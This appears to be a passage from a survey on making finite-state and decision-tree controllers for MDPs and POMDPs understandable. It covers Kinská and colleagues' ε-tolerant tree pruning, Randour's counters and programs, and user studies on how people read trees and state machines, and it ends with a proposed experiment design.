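Kinská and colleagues give the example of a robot on a hillside that has to reach a place in need of repair. Each time it moves, there is a 10 per cent chance that it slides south instead, possibly into an obstacle. The previous version of the program represents an optimal policy with 33 tree nodes. Removing irrelevant decisions reduces this to 21 without any loss. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the policy is to go up to the top edge, then right as far as the edge, then down. The full tree contains this plan too, but its exceptions make the plan hard to see.

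They tested the program on 38 problems, took the smallest tree from 12 settings, and counted a tree as explainable if it had at most 15 nodes.

| Largest allowed loss ε | Problems with a tree of at most 15 nodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 30 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the first small increase in ε. With ε = 0.01, 18 problems needed only a single leaf. Part of the gain may be technical, since numerical instability prevented some problems from being handled at ε = 0.

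Some of these results are more informative about the problem than about the policy. For a protocol in which several processes compete for a shared resource, the previous version produced a tree with 171,373 nodes. The new version produces one with a single node, because one simple rule guarantees success. In another protocol, processes pass tokens around until only one token is left. The previous version's tree had 1,317 nodes, and the new version's is empty because every possible schedule succeeds with probability 1. In a third problem, two stations share a communication line. The tree shrank from 125 nodes to five with ε = 0.000001 and to three with ε = 0.01, which removes the rule for handling collisions.

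A tree with a single leaf can still lead to different actions, because the policy chooses at random among the available actions in any state where the leaf's action isn't available. A loss of 0.01 can also be large. If the best policy has an accident in 0.1 per cent of runs, the simplified one may have an accident in 1.1 per cent. If the best policy succeeds with a probability below ε, a policy that always fails is within the tolerance, so the program can return a trivial tree.

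A program could prune the trees inside a POMDP controller in the same way and have a model checker recompute the value after each cut. Kinská and colleagues don't do this for POMDPs, but their program handles some fully observed tasks that need memory, such as picking up a package and then delivering it. It treats the current node as another variable, so a tree can contain a test such as "node number ≤ 2". The node numbers are arbitrary and may change from run to run, so such a test means almost nothing to a reader. Kinská and colleagues doubt that automata explain much when the task is complicated, and suggest that meaningful node labels could help.

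### Counters and programs

A decision tree shortens the tables but doesn't reduce the number of nodes, so it can't simplify a controller that needs 1,001 nodes to count. Randour describes controllers that have counters in addition to nodes. With a counter, the waiting agent only has to add 1 after each wait and, when the count reaches N, make the trip and reset the counter to 0. A reader can also see immediately what would change if N were 2,000, which is hard to see in a graph.

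The counter makes the policy shorter to write down but not necessarily easier to verify. A model checker that builds the induced Markov chain still has to distinguish all the counter's values, just as it had to distinguish the nodes.

Programs are more flexible still, and Randour considers them inherently understandable because they resemble ordinary code. However, they tend to depend on the language the designer used to describe the problem, which makes the methods hard to generalise. Randour also mentions strategy machines, which are modelled on Turing machines and are powerful but difficult to construct and analyse. They suggest another way to measure complexity, by the time a policy takes to reach a decision.

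The simplest representation depends on the policy. Trees suit the grid with coordinates, a counter suits the waiting agent, and a two-node graph is hard to improve on for the caregiver who feeds the baby once and then ignores the next sound. Randour argues for a theory of complexity that doesn't depend on any one representation, but no such theory exists yet.

### What experiments with people have tested

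All the measures above count elements of the representation. Kinská and colleagues note that how well people understand a tree depends on the complexity of its tests as well as its size. Their limit of 15 nodes is a convention, and Azeem and colleagues judged for themselves whether the trees led to an "aha" moment.

The closest experiments mostly tested policies without memory. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 participants a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network for balancing a pole on a cart, and asked them to work out what each would do. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) compared a tree, the same policy written as a paragraph, and a neural network on two driving tasks. Participants worked out the policy's output more accurately with the tree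 or the paragraph than with the network (p < 0.05), needed less time and rated both more interpretable (p < 0.001 for each). Telling participants about the driving situation did not significantly raise their ratings, and they were slightly less accurate with this context.

*ReShap* (2026) used much the same task as the Ms. Pac-Man experiment described earlier, with 50 participants. It recorded their accuracy, their response times and, after four trials, their trust in the tree on a scale from 1 to 5. Such experiments show that people can follow a tree in front of them, and can do so better than they can follow a neural network, but not that they would notice a rover going in circles.

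Software engineers have tested how well people understand hand-designed state machines, as opposed to ones computed by a solver. *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments in three studies, whose participants included students and, in the last study, professionals. A statechart is a diagram of a system's states and the events that move it between them, and a composite state groups several states into one larger box. The results did not seem to show that composite states made the diagrams easier to understand. This surprised the researchers, because conventional wisdom holds that such grouping helps people understand complex systems. Reducing the number of boxes at the top level therefore does not guarantee better understanding.

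*The Impact of Structural Complexity on the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams* used three more experiments to build a model that predicts how understandable a diagram is from its structure, but describes the model as preliminary. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson tested six features of state-machine specifications with examples from aerospace. They treated the layout of the states and how transition conditions are written as separate factors, and this distinction matters for controllers too.

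Other evidence comes from engineers' opinions. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) studied a company that had replaced state machines with behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's tasks and conditions in a hierarchy. Participants found the behaviour trees easier to understand but harder to start programming with. In an accompanying survey, most respondents also thought behaviour trees made a robot's decisions easier to understand. Of those who disagreed, one found state machines clearer, and another said the people they worked with knew state machines better. Familiarity may therefore matter as much as the representation. The study did not measure whether anyone understood a robot's behaviour correctly.

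### Testing whether people can predict a controller

Some experiments do ask people to predict behaviour. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants saw an agent's actions in some states and had to predict its actions in others. The researchers chose test states so that all actions were equally common, which meant nobody could score well by always naming the same action. In one of the tasks, they also left out states with several equally good actions.

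*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) asked two groups of 54 people how an agent in a Zelda-like game would get from one situation to another. One group chose between sequences of single moves, and the other between sequences of larger capabilities. For the rover, this would be like comparing a list of moves with the phrase "going in circles".

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) comes closest to finite-state controllers. Ten people acted out ten handwritten state machines without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of this behaviour and predicted the next five actions. ROTE, which infers short programs from observed behaviour, predicted people's next actions about as accurately as the 25 observers did. The observers never saw a state machine, so the experiment tested how well they could guess a pattern and did not test whether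 a graph helps them understand it.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people understand finite-state controllers computed for POMDPs, or whether fewer nodes make them easier to understand. Such an experiment would have to vary the number of nodes and the size of the tables separately, since a controller with two nodes and a thousand observations may be harder to understand than one with ten nodes and three observations. It could also show the same controller to different groups as a table, as trees or with a counter, so that any difference in understanding would come from the representation. All participants would need to learn the environment first.

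The questions should include pairs of histories that end in the same observation but in different nodes. Otherwise, a participant who ignores the controller's memory could still get most answers right. With the two-node controller for the baby, for example, participants would have to say what the caregiver does when the baby cries after a quiet spell and what the caregiver does when it cries straight after a feed.

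To cover the different meanings of "explainable", participants could do several tasks: name the next action with the controller in front of them, predict the next ten actions without looking at it, say what would have changed a particular action, and find an error deliberately added to the controller. The experiment would record accuracy and time for each task, along with participants' confidence, since people may feel they understand a small graph when they don't. Participants could also describe the controller in their own words, and people who had never seen it could use these descriptions to predict what it does.
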